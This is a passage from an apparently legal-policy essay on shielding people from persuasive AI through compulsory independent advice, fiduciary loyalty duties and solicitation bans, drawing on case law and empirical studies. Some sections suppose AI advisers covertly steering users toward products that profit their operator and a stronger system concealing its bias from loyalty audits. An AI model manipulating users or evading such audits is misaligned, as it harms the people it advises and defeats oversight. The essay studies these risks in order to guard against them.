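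A common answer to the suspicion is proof that the person had independent advice, but Nicholls warned that such proof isn't conclusive. Someone can understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under another person's influence, so the court has to ask whether the advice freed them from that influence.

### How *Etridge* works

*Etridge* combined eight appeals, all of which began when a wife put up her home as security for her husband's debts or his company's. The wives later said that their husbands had pressured or misled them. The banks usually knew nothing about it, but the judges held that a bank should realise there is a risk whenever one partner guarantees the other's debts. To be sure of keeping its security, the bank must:

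1. write to the wife directly, tell her that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she can't dispute the deal later, and ask her to choose the solicitor
2. send the solicitor the figures, including what the husband already owes and the terms of the new loan
3. pass on any suspicion that he has misled or pressured her
4. wait for the solicitor's written confirmation

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and use plain language. The solicitor needs to tell her that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, that the bank might increase the loan without asking her, and how much she would be liable for. The solicitor should also go through what she and her husband own, tell her that the choice is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or negotiate terms, such as a limit on her liability.

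A solicitor who thinks the deal is bad should tell the wife so and explain why, but normally can't stop it. The solicitor should refuse to act only when it is "glaringly obvious" that she is being grievously wronged. Nicholls also let the husband's solicitor advise the wife if there was no conflict of interest, mainly because a separate solicitor would cost the husband more. If the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue the solicitor, but the bank can normally still take the house.

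The rule now also covers some joint loans. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a couple had remortgaged their home for £384,000, and the bank expected £39,500 of that to pay off the man's own debts. The UK Supreme Court held that this was enough to require the *Etridge* steps, which the bank hadn't taken.

### Advice that protects the bank

Critics say the advice has become a formality. In *Etridge*, the wives' lawyers called it a charade, and Nicholls found the quality of some of it disturbing. Law Gazette's *Family law* points out that the procedure lets a lender shift its loss to the solicitor.

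The best evidence comes from *Commerce over care* (Rowan, 2025), which analyses interviews from 2018 with 22 solicitors who gave this advice. Seventeen worked through a checklist sent by the lender. Fifteen insisted that it wasn't their job to judge whether the client should sign, and only two had ever advised a client against signing. Rowan asked 12 of them what they would do if a colleague saw the client leave the building visibly upset with her husband. One of the 12 suggested that she might have hay fever, and seven would probably have sent the bank its confirmation without contacting her again.

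The client often hadn't really chosen the solicitor, either. *Commerce over Care* (Rowan, 2021), an earlier thesis on the same research, reports that 19 of the 22 solicitors had received some of these clients through referrals, often from the lender's or the borrower's side. One solicitor who had given up the work called the independence "a complete myth", saying that anyone who told a client not to sign would get no more referrals.

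The sample was small, and nearly all the solicitors were commercial lawyers, most of them near Birmingham. But people rarely make their own work sound worse than it is. The interviews can't show how many wives would have been better off refusing a guarantee, since it may save the business that supports the family.

### Donors, employees and dying patients

Other schemes give the adviser a different employer, a different paymaster or more power.

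| Decision | Who chooses the adviser | Who pays | Can the adviser stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing a partner's debts, England | The guarantor, often after a referral | Usually the borrower | Only by refusing to confirm the advice |
| Donating an organ, United States | The transplant hospital | The hospital | Depends on the hospital |
| Donating an organ, UK | The hospital, from an official list | Usually the health service | The regulator decides after the adviser reports |
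| Signing away employment claims, UK | The employee | Usually the employer, up to a limit | No, but most waivers fail without advice |
| Assisted dying, Oregon | Usually the first doctor | The patient or an insurer | Yes, but the patient can try another doctor |

Since 2007, American transplant hospitals have had to give every living donor an independent advocate. The advocate can't routinely work on transplants, and must make sure the donor's decision is informed and free from coercion. When Jennifer Steel and colleagues surveyed 120 advocates for a 2012 article, they found that training and practice varied widely, especially in how advocates handled ethical problems.

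In the UK, an independent assessor interviews a living organ donor and the recipient, separately and together, and reports to the Human Tissue Authority, which must approve the donation. The Authority approves almost all donations. That could mean coercion is rare, hospitals have already turned away the doubtful cases, or interviews seldom reveal coercion. In 2022 a consultant at a London hospital turned down a young man from Lagos who seemed to understand little about donating a kidney. A jury later convicted a Nigerian politician of conspiring to exploit him. The consultant worked for the transplant hospital, so the power to refuse a donation may sometimes matter more than complete independence.

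Transplant teams also often protect a reluctant donor by telling the family only that the person is unsuitable. The wives in Rowan's research don't have this protection, because if a solicitor refuses to confirm the advice, the husband will want to know why.

Employees choose their own adviser before signing a settlement agreement, in which they give up claims against their employer. The adviser must be insured and can't also act for the employer, but only has to explain what the agreement means and which rights it ends. In *McWilliam v Glasgow City Council* (2011), an appeal tribunal held that the adviser needn't say whether the offer is good. Most of these agreements are private, so nobody counts how often advice leads an employee to refuse or get a better offer.

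Under Oregon's assisted-dying law, a second doctor must confirm that the patient is terminally ill, capable, informed and acting voluntarily. The second doctor must be qualified, but the law doesn't forbid ties to the first. If either doctor suspects that a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, a specialist must assess the patient. Linda Ganzini and colleagues reported in 2008 that 3 of 18 patients who received a lethal prescription met the criteria for depression. Depression doesn't always impair judgement, so these prescriptions may have been lawful, but the finding suggests two doctors can miss the same problem. The state's figures cover only patients who received a prescription, so they don't show how often the second doctor refuses.

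### When the adviser and the persuader are both AI

Suppose the law required the young woman to get advice before signing the insurer's release, but let her get it from an AI. That AI might be the same model as the insurer's chatbot, with different instructions.

Nicholls let one solicitor act for both husband and wife because the solicitor would owe duties to the wife alone while advising her. The nearest equivalent for an AI is an instruction to act only for the claimant. That might correct a bias towards the insurer, but not a mistake that both systems make, such as underestimating how often leg injuries like hers need a second operation.

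Getting a second opinion from a different company's AI helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could explain part of the overlap.

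Models' shared errors don't seem to come only from hard questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, judge which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In a larger group of leading models, adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation. By the researchers' formula, n judges with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4.

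The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The correlation was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures shows the trade-off:

| Second adviser | Catches the first model's mistakes | Objects when the first model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, fully independent | 92% | 8% |
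| Another leading model | 40% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 33% |

The small model catches more mistakes, but it also flags a third of the good answers, so people would soon stop listening to it. She needs an adviser that is both accurate and different, which is harder to find.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real medical cases that doctors had picked because they expected AI to get them wrong. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. The cases were few and unusually hard, and overall the systems agreed only modestly more than chance predicts (74% against 67%). Still, a patient with that X-ray who consulted all seven systems could have mistaken their shared error for confirmation.

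Similar models may also find each other's arguments convincing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An AI adviser might therefore rate a similar model's arguments too highly. None of these studies tested the key question of whether an argument that persuades one model also persuades others.

To check that the adviser is independent, a regulator should run it and the insurer's chatbot on the same settled claims and count how often they make the same mistake. Different brand names aren't enough to establish independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. The adviser's company should also earn nothing from the insurer, or it will have the same reason to keep quiet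 as a solicitor who depends on referrals.

A human adviser doesn't solve the problem if she gets her answer from an AI. A lawyer who asks the insurer's model to summarise the release is letting the other side decide what to discuss, much as Rowan's solicitors did with the lender's checklist. She could read the release and write down her own concerns first, then use an AI to look for anything she missed.

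### Should the adviser hear the argument?

An adviser who never hears the persuader can't be won over, but she also can't correct what her client has been told. If the insurer's chatbot told the client that second operations were rare, the adviser needs to know, or she may spend the meeting explaining the wrong thing.

*Etridge* partly separates the facts from the husband's argument by requiring the solicitor to get the figures from the bank and see the wife without her husband. This doesn't always keep his influence out. One of Rowan's solicitors used to reassure husbands beforehand that he wouldn't talk their wives out of signing.

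An adviser to someone who has been talking to a chatbot could work in two stages. She would first give a written opinion based on the medical records and the release, and only then read the conversation. If the conversation changed her mind, she would have to name the fact responsible. This would prevent a clever argument from influencing her first opinion, while still letting her correct what the chatbot had said. The process would cost more, and a strong enough persuader might get around the requirement to name a fact by supplying one that was true but unimportant.

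### Which decisions are worth the cost

Suppose advice costs $500, one person in ten is about to make a $50,000 mistake, and the adviser talks one in five of those people out of it. The advice then saves an average of $1,000 per person, so it is worth requiring. If the mistake would cost only $1,000, the average saving is $20, which is less than the advice costs.

A more persuasive AI could increase the need for advice while making the advice less effective. If the AI led three people in ten into the mistake, the same advice would save $3,000 per person. But if it also left them so convinced that the adviser could change only one mind in fifty, the saving would fall to $300.

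AI advice could cost far less than $500, which would justify requiring it for smaller decisions, but each compulsory step takes time and gets people used to clicking through. The requirement makes most sense for decisions that are large, hard to reverse and profitable for the persuader, such as giving up an injury claim or pledging a home. It should also be easy to tell when the requirement applies. In *Waller-Edwards*, the UK Supreme Court rejected a test that weighed the purpose of the whole loan, because a lender needs to know from the face of the deal whether the rule applies.

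### What independent advice relies on

Compulsory advice depends most on an adviser who can check the persuader and is willing to say that the deal is bad. A careful human could probably do this against the AI systems measured so far. A hypothetical stronger system might leave out facts without any human adviser noticing. An AI adviser would help only if it didn't share the persuader's blind spots.

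Mandatory advice requires less of the person being advised than ordinary disclosure does. She can't skip the meeting, so a persuader gains nothing by talking her out of seeking advice, as Miss Allcard's order tried to do with its rules. But the persuader can prepare her for the meeting. A chatbot could tell her that the adviser is bound to mention a second operation, and explain why she needn't worry. If a hypothetical system did this superhumanly well, an adviser who could only advise might achieve little. Giving the adviser a veto would protect more people but also stop some who had good reasons to go ahead.

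Someone must be liable for bad advice. A solicitor can be sued, and an AI adviser's operator could be required to carry insurance, as advisers on settlement agreements are. *Etridge* also suggests a way to hold the persuader accountable. A court might ask a company to justify a deal that favoured it, without any proof of pressure, if the customer had trusted the company's AI assistant with her finances for years.

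If AI persuaders prompted millions of additional serious decisions, meetings with human advisers would probably become shorter and rely more on checklists, unless lawmakers required advice for only a few kinds of decisions.

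## Duties of loyalty for advisers

An independent adviser checks the persuader from outside. Fiduciary law instead requires the persuader to be on the client's side.

Suppose the young woman wins $200,000 and keeps about $133,000 after paying her lawyer. A financial adviser suggests that she put most of it into an annuity, an insurance contract that turns savings into a later income. He knows far more about annuities than she does and would win any argument about them. Fiduciary law doesn't remove this advantage, but it requires him to use his knowledge and skill for her benefit. When he does, his persuasiveness helps her. For example, he may be the only person who can persuade her not to lend all the money to a cousin.

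### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary's most distinctive duty is loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of the fiduciary's own. The duty of care requires competent advice based on enough knowledge of the client. A client needs both, because a loyal adviser can still choose investments badly. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds the duties of good faith, which means using authority only for purposes the client would expect, and candour, which means telling clients what they need to know to protect themselves.

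A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and a member of the family bought shares in a company using information they had obtained while acting for the trust. The trust already owned part of the company, so it profited too. The House of Lords accepted that the two had acted honestly but still made them hand over their profit, less an allowance for their work.

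This rule is harsh on honest people, but it means judges don't have to work out what an adviser would have done without the conflict. That is useful against a skilled persuader, who can find a good reason for almost any recommendation.

Paying advisers by results doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Suppose the insurer had offered to settle for $105,000, of which the young woman's lawyer would get $35,000. With a 60% chance of winning $200,000, a trial would bring him $40,000 on average, and the extra $5,000 would hardly pay for weeks of work. She would get $10,000 more on average from a trial than from the settlement. He therefore has a reason to oversell the settlement, and only his duty of loyalty forbids it.

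A client can sue a disloyal adviser for her losses or for the adviser's profits. Taking away profits is a weak deterrent when few breaches come to light. An adviser who earns $5,000 from each of ten disloyal sales and has to repay the profit from one still keeps $45,000. Regulators can also impose fines or take away a licence, which costs an adviser far more. But misconduct often doesn't end a career. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over it, 44% found another job in the industry within a year.

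### Who has to be loyal in American finance

The leading American case on advisers' conflicts of interest is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The company published an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit when the price rose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, wanted the company to tell its subscribers about these trades. The lower courts refused to order this because nobody had shown that the company meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money.

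The Supreme Court held that the SEC didn't have to show either. Justice Goldberg reasoned that someone who trades this way may choose shares for a quick jump in price instead of long-term growth, perhaps without realising it. He wrote that Congress meant "to eliminate, or at least to expose," such conflicts. The SEC had asked only for disclosure, so the company could have kept trading on its own tips as long as it told subscribers. American investment advisers can keep many conflicts today if they disclose them fully and the client consents.

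Brokers, who earn commissions on what they sell, have a lighter duty. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and not to put their own interests first. Firms must disclose conflicts and end time-limited sales contests for particular investments. But brokers can still take commissions, and they normally have no duty to monitor the investment after the sale.

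Advice about workplace retirement savings can fall under a stricter law, which generally bans fiduciaries from taking pay that varies with their advice unless they qualify for an exemption. That makes it important who counts as a fiduciary. Under a test from 1975, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), people who don't control the money themselves count only if they meet all five parts:

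- they give advice about the value of investments or whether to buy or sell them
- they do so regularly
- they and the client have agreed to the arrangement
- both understand that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions
- they tailor the advice to the client's needs

A salesperson who meets a retiring worker once, and persuades her to move her life savings out of her employer's plan, can fail the second part of the 1975 test. The Labor Department tried to close this gap in 2024 with a rule that would have applied the highest standard of care to such one-time transfers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Two Texas courts suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in March 2026. The 1975 test therefore still applies, and the department announced in *US Department of Labor restores long-standing investment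 advice rule* (2026) that it had no current plans for a replacement. It left the regulation of brokers and insurance agents to the SEC and the states.

Daniel Aronowitz, the official in charge, said the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the customer. His description is fair when both people know they are taking part in a sale, but a customer who has never bought an annuity may not know whether she is talking to an adviser or a salesperson.

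### Does advice follow the adviser's interests?

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained people posing as clients on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some brought portfolios that reflected a common mistake, such as buying last year's best performers or holding too much of their employer's stock. Others already had what most economists would recommend, a diversified set of low-fee funds that track a market index.

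The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes that were profitable for them. They encouraged clients to chase returns and tried to move even those with index funds into more expensive, actively managed funds. They recommended actively managed funds in about half of all visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten.

Some of the advisers may have believed what they were saying. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero studied more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and found that most invested their own money as they invested their clients', trading often and buying expensive funds. They continued to do so after leaving the industry. A duty of loyalty can't correct sincere mistakes, so clients have to rely on the duty of care for protection against them.

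*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, tests whether a legal duty improves advice, which the audit didn't do. Some American states treat brokers as fiduciaries and others don't, so the researchers compared annuity sales in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. They used registered investment advisers, who are fiduciaries everywhere, to check for other differences between the two sides.

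Customers whose brokers had the duty bought annuities with risk-adjusted returns about 0.25 percentage points a year higher. If the young woman's $133,000 grew at 5.25% a year instead of 5%, she would have about $17,000 more after 20 years. There were somewhat fewer brokerage firms where the duty applied, but there was no clear drop in total annuity sales. This is the best evidence that a legal duty changes what advisers recommend, though it covers only one product from one provider.

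### When disclosure makes advice worse

Capital Gains had to reveal its conflict on the theory that subscribers could then allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in a 2005 experiment. Some students saw jars of coins only from a distance and earned more for guessing their value accurately. Others acted as advisers and could examine the jars closely.

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion | Average guess |
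|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From high guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From high guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4.00. The guessers discounted the advice more, but only enough to cancel about two-thirds of that increase. Their individual guesses were less accurate, and they earned less than guessers who hadn't learned of the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

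The students were strangers with no reputation to protect, so professionals may behave better. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest often avoided the conflict if they could. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict could trust the advice less yet follow it more often, apparently because refusing felt like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

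People may find it less awkward to refuse a chatbot than a human adviser, which would make disclosure work better. But exaggeration could get worse. Human advisers may exaggerate because they feel that disclosure has given them permission. With an AI system, the developer can measure how much users discount its advice and train it to push harder by the same amount.

### Removing the commission

Britain and Australia decided that disclosing commissions wasn't enough and banned some of them. Since the end of 2012, British advisers have had to charge clients an agreed fee for advice on new retail investments instead of taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend. Australia introduced a similar ban in 2013, along with a duty to act in clients' best interests, but it still allows capped commissions on life insurance.

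A 2014 review for the British regulator found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions. The main drawback of banning commissions is that many people won't or can't pay a visible fee. About 9% of British adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, although few people had paid for full advice before the ban either. In Australia, the number of advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023. The fall is weak evidence against banning commissions, because the banks were leaving the business after a public inquiry into misconduct, and the government had introduced tougher qualification requirements.

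Fees create conflicts too. An adviser who charges 1% a year of the money he manages loses $600 a year if the young woman withdraws $60,000 to pay off a debt. But his pay no longer depends on which fund she buys, so he has less reason to steer her towards an expensive one. AI could make advice without commission cheap enough for people who can't afford a human adviser.

### Can a company be loyal to its users?

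Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known proposal for applying fiduciary duties to technology companies. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea back to the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr in 2001. Balkin argued in 2016 that companies such as Facebook and Google resemble doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, tell them a great deal and can't see what they do with it. He proposed making these companies "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty towards their users.

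Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns nearly all its money by using personal data to sell advertising, its shareholders gain from the practices that harm its users. A doctor also has financial interests, but doesn't make a living mainly by helping advertisers target patients. Khan and Pozen also worried that the duty would be hard to enforce and might replace stronger measures, such as breaking up the companies.

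Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law required AI companies to be loyal to users, shareholders would have no legal grounds to object when a company complied. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override their duties to shareholders.

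The economic part is stronger. A company that profits whenever its AI misleads users will keep looking for ways to mislead them that nobody can prove. Whether loyalty is realistic therefore depends on how the company makes money. A company that charges a monthly subscription whatever the user decides has much less reason to mislead than one that earns a commission on the annuity.

Even a subscription doesn't guarantee loyalty, because the company still wants users to come back. Lange argues that developers have a conflict of interest whenever they train an AI assistant to increase engagement or revenue, since what keeps users talking isn't always good for them. He thinks this is harder to fix than a human adviser's commission, because the commission is separate from the adviser's judgement, whereas training for engagement shapes the advice itself. He would require developers to remove the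 conflict if possible, otherwise to keep it from influencing the system, and to stop the activity if they can do neither.

### When a chatbot takes on the role of adviser

Several proposals from 2026 apply fiduciary duties to AI systems that behave like advisers, a narrower group than all large technology platforms. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that Balkin's idea of treating platforms as fiduciaries never took hold in law because people don't give a platform a defined task or trust it as they trust an adviser. Companies now invite that trust by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

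Marks would have courts look at how a company designs and markets a system, what the system tells users about itself, and how users rely on it. What the AI says in conversation could therefore create a duty the company never planned to take on. Suppose a bank launches a chatbot to answer questions about account fees. If the chatbot tells a customer that it will look after her interests and then recommends the bank's annuity, the bank might owe her loyalty on that recommendation. Marks adds that a line in the terms of service shouldn't release the bank from that duty.

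*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) likewise bases the duty on design that makes a system seem like an attentive human adviser. The system would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, eliminate them, or decline to advise. For example, if payday lenders had funded a chatbot's operator, the chatbot would have to mention this when someone asked about business loans. The coin-jar experiment suggests that disclosure would be the weakest of the three.

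Marks thinks courts can begin this work now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation will be needed, at least for AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel. They argue that agency law, which requires people who act for others to be loyal to them, applies only if the user has direct control over the agent. The two views are compatible, since courts can find fiduciary duties outside agency law. But deciding case by case would leave companies and users unsure for years which duties apply.

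In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid AI agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026. Existing rules are already stricter for software in one respect. The Labor Department's exemption that lets fiduciaries take commissions on retirement advice doesn't cover advice generated solely by a website, so a company whose chatbot met the 1975 test for fiduciaries would need another exemption to take commissions.

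### Who should owe the duty?

*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) proposes giving fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that software has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. Suspending a chatbot's licence wouldn't hurt it either, so the duty has to fall on people or companies who would lose something by breaching it.

It is less clear who should owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, toolmakers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Lange would hold whoever has control responsible, with the duty shared when control is shared. A developer that trained a model to flatter users would answer for the flattery, and a bank that instructed the model to favour its own annuities would answer for that bias.

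This is sensible, but it could leave the young woman suing two companies that blame each other. A better rule for her would hold the company that offered her the advice liable for all of it, and let that company recover its losses from the developer. Neither rule helps much if she gets the advice from an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, a case Lange leaves open.

### Detecting disloyalty

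Nobody can enforce a duty of loyalty until someone notices that an adviser has broken it. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that users can't see an agent steering them towards a more expensive partner hotel, and that each user loses too little to justify a lawsuit. If a chatbot costs ten million people $20 each, the company gains up to $200 million and perhaps nobody sues.

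A superhumanly persuasive AI, whether a system measured so far or a stronger hypothetical one, will probably give good reasons for its recommendations when an auditor asks. Ignoring those reasons and looking at what clients end up buying is safer. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers a framework for testing loyalty through an agent's observable behaviour.

Suppose an AI system recommends an expensive fund to 30% of clients when the fund pays the operator nothing, and to 33% when it pays a commission. A tester would need about 3,800 simulated clients under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many tests is easy with software, but it would be impractical with actors visiting offices in Boston.

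The comparison fails if the developer built the preference in during training, because the system may then favour the fund whatever the tester tells it about commissions. The tester can instead compare its recommendations with an outside standard. If two funds track the same market, the cheaper one is nearly always better, so a system that keeps recommending the expensive one is either disloyal or incompetent, both of which breach a duty. There is no such standard for whether the young woman should settle her claim. A hypothetical stronger system might also steer only the clients for whom the expensive choice was defensible, and then even its total recommendations could fail to reveal the bias.

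An adviser's internal records can show problems that clients can't see from the advice itself. In 2022 three companies in the Charles Schwab group paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over an automated investment adviser, without admitting or denying the charges. The service charged no advisory fee but kept 6% to 29.4% of clients' money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. Schwab told clients that it had chosen these amounts by a disciplined method. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions without reducing their risk.

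Lange would require developers to keep records of why they made decisions that affect users, and to separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour. Such records help only if the people writing them put down their real reasons, whether out of honesty or carelessness. Removing the payment that creates the conflict is more reliable, because the operator then has little reason to build a disloyal system and the auditor has less to find.

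### Persuaders who never promised loyalty

A person normally owes a fiduciary duty only if they have undertaken to act for someone else. The insurer's agent who visited the young woman in hospital had to be honest with her, but he owed her no duty of loyalty because he worked for the other side and had told her so.

The UK Supreme Court applied this distinction to car dealers in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025). The dealers had arranged loans for customers who knew little or nothing about the commissions the dealers received from the lenders. The court held that the dealers weren't fiduciaries, because they were plainly trying to sell cars at a profit and had never promised to set aside their own interests. One customer still recovered the commission, which made up 55% of what he paid for the credit, under a separate law against unfair credit agreements.

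An insurer's chatbot that opened with "I work for the insurance company" would probably also stay outside fiduciary law. Marks's test might apply if the chatbot later claimed to be looking after the person it was talking to, but its operator could train it never to claim that. The experiments with disclosure cards showed that people resist more when they know a persuader's aim, but a hypothetical stronger system might persuade them anyway. Fiduciary law would then protect people from persuaders who pretend to be on their side, but not from one that openly works for the other side.

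The law can stop companies from blurring the line between loyal advisers and other persuaders, for example by banning the word "adviser" for any AI whose operator profits from the user's choice. It can't require every persuader to be loyal to the person being persuaded, because insurers have to be able to dispute claims and sellers have to be able to sell.

### Loyalty and the four conditions

A duty of loyalty depends above all on having someone to hold accountable. A licensed company with assets can be held to the duty, whether its AI is a system researchers have measured or a hypothetical stronger one, but an anonymous operator realistically can't be.

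A duty of loyalty relies less on having someone who can match the persuader's skill. If the duty works, nobody has to out-argue the AI, because the AI is arguing for the client. Auditors still have to check that the AI is doing this, and counting outcomes should let them check the systems that have been measured. For a hypothetical stronger system, they would have to rely more on banning conflicts of interest than on detecting their effects.

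A disloyal human adviser can harm only the clients he has time to meet, but an AI can give the same slanted advice to millions of people in a week. Regulators would need to inspect the AI before launch and after each major change, instead of waiting for complaints. A single correction would also reach every user at once, which is impossible with thousands of human advisers.

The young woman can benefit from a loyal adviser without understanding annuities, but she has to know which adviser is loyal. That could become harder if she talks to loyal advisers and other advisers through the same friendly chat window.

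## Keeping persuaders away from vulnerable people

The law can keep the insurer's agent out of the room of the young woman in traction for a while, even though it can't make him loyal to her. In the United States, the best-known rules of this kind apply to lawyers, and nearly every state forbids them to solicit injured strangers in person. Bans like these would have an unusual advantage against a superhumanly persuasive AI, because they would stop its arguments from reaching people, so nobody would have to rebut them. But they would also block true and useful information.

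### The lawyer with a tape recorder

On February 13, 1974, an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car accident while picking up his mail. An uninsured driver had hit a car driven by Carol McClintock, an 18-year-old Ohralik knew slightly. He phoned her parents, then found her in traction in hospital and asked her to sign an agreement. She wanted to talk to her parents first. Ohralik went to their house with a tape recorder hidden under his raincoat and found that the family's own insurance would pay Carol and her injured passenger up to $12,500 each. Two days later, Carol signed the agreement, which gave him a third of whatever she recovered.

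Ohralik also went uninvited to see Carol's passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, who was 18 too and had just left hospital. He offered her a "little tip" about the insurance and said that hiring him wouldn't cost her anything, because his fee would come out of the insurance money. She told him she didn't really understand what was going on, but she said "O.K." Her mother tried to cancel the next day, and he insisted that they had a binding agreement. Both women dismissed him, and he sued them. Carol eventually paid him $4,166.66 and paid another $900 to the lawyer who replaced him.

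All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that Ohio could punish the lawyer, although nobody had proved that he harmed either woman. The Court objected to the pressure at the bedside, the lack of witnesses and the invasion of the patient's privacy. It contrasted such a visit with an advertisement, which people can ignore.

A footnote explains why it matters who starts the conversation. Unlike Wanda, someone who seeks out a lawyer has chosen whom to see and when, has had a chance to ask family or friends, and has decided whether to bring anyone along.

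Ohralik's tip was apparently correct, as Justice Marshall pointed out in a separate opinion. Ohio's rule allowed him to give it but barred him from taking the women on as clients afterwards, so that he couldn't use the information to win their business.

### What a state has to prove

The U.S. Constitution protects commercial speech, such as an offer to sell something, but less strongly than political speech. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may simply ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict any other commercial speech, it must show three things:

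1. It has a substantial interest to protect.
2. The restriction directly advances that interest.
3. The restriction is in reasonable proportion to it.

Three later cases show how much the limits on solicitation depend on the persuader, the target and the means of contact. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), a lawyer wanted to write to people who were about to lose their homes, urging them to "Call NOW, don't wait". Kentucky banned letters aimed at people known to have a particular legal problem, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Justice Brennan accepted that these homeowners might be as overwhelmed as an accident victim, but they could put a letter in a drawer, with no lawyer there to press them for an answer. The state could also require the lawyer to file a copy, which would provide a record of what he said. Brennan added that a state can't ban a message just because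 it efficiently reaches the people who need it.

In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court ruled eight to one that Scott Fane, an accountant, could phone businesses in Florida to offer his services. It contrasted accountants, whose training emphasises objectivity, with lawyers, who train as advocates. The people Fane wanted to reach were experienced executives who usually had an accountant already, met him in their own offices and took their time to decide. Florida also presented no studies or even anecdotes showing that such calls did harm.

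Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought a professional's power to overawe people comes from expertise as well as from training in persuasion. Her view fits AI better, because the systems measured so far out-persuade champion debaters whatever their makers intended, even if a company could say that it built its chatbot to inform people, as an accountant does. A public chatbot also talks to hospital patients as well as executives.

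Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on lawyers writing to accident victims or their relatives within 30 days of the accident. This time Florida had evidence. Its lawyers were sending 700,000 targeted letters a year, 40% of them to accident victims or their survivors. In a survey of people who had received lawyers' letters, 45% thought the letters were designed to exploit "gullible or unstable people", and 27% said they thought less of the legal profession as a result. The state's bar also submitted complaints, including one about a letter that arrived three days after a funeral.

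Justice Kennedy objected that the bar had supplied no actual surveys and little about how it chose the people it asked. The evidence was also about whether the letters offended people. It didn't show that recipients hired worse lawyers or settled for less, which is a more serious weakness for anyone hoping to use the case against AI. People who enjoy talking to an AI might rarely complain about it, even if they decided badly, and donors in Hackenburg's experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the human canvassers. A state defending a ban on AI contact should therefore collect evidence about decisions, such as how much injured people settled for with and without it.

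### Who loses when lawyers must stay away

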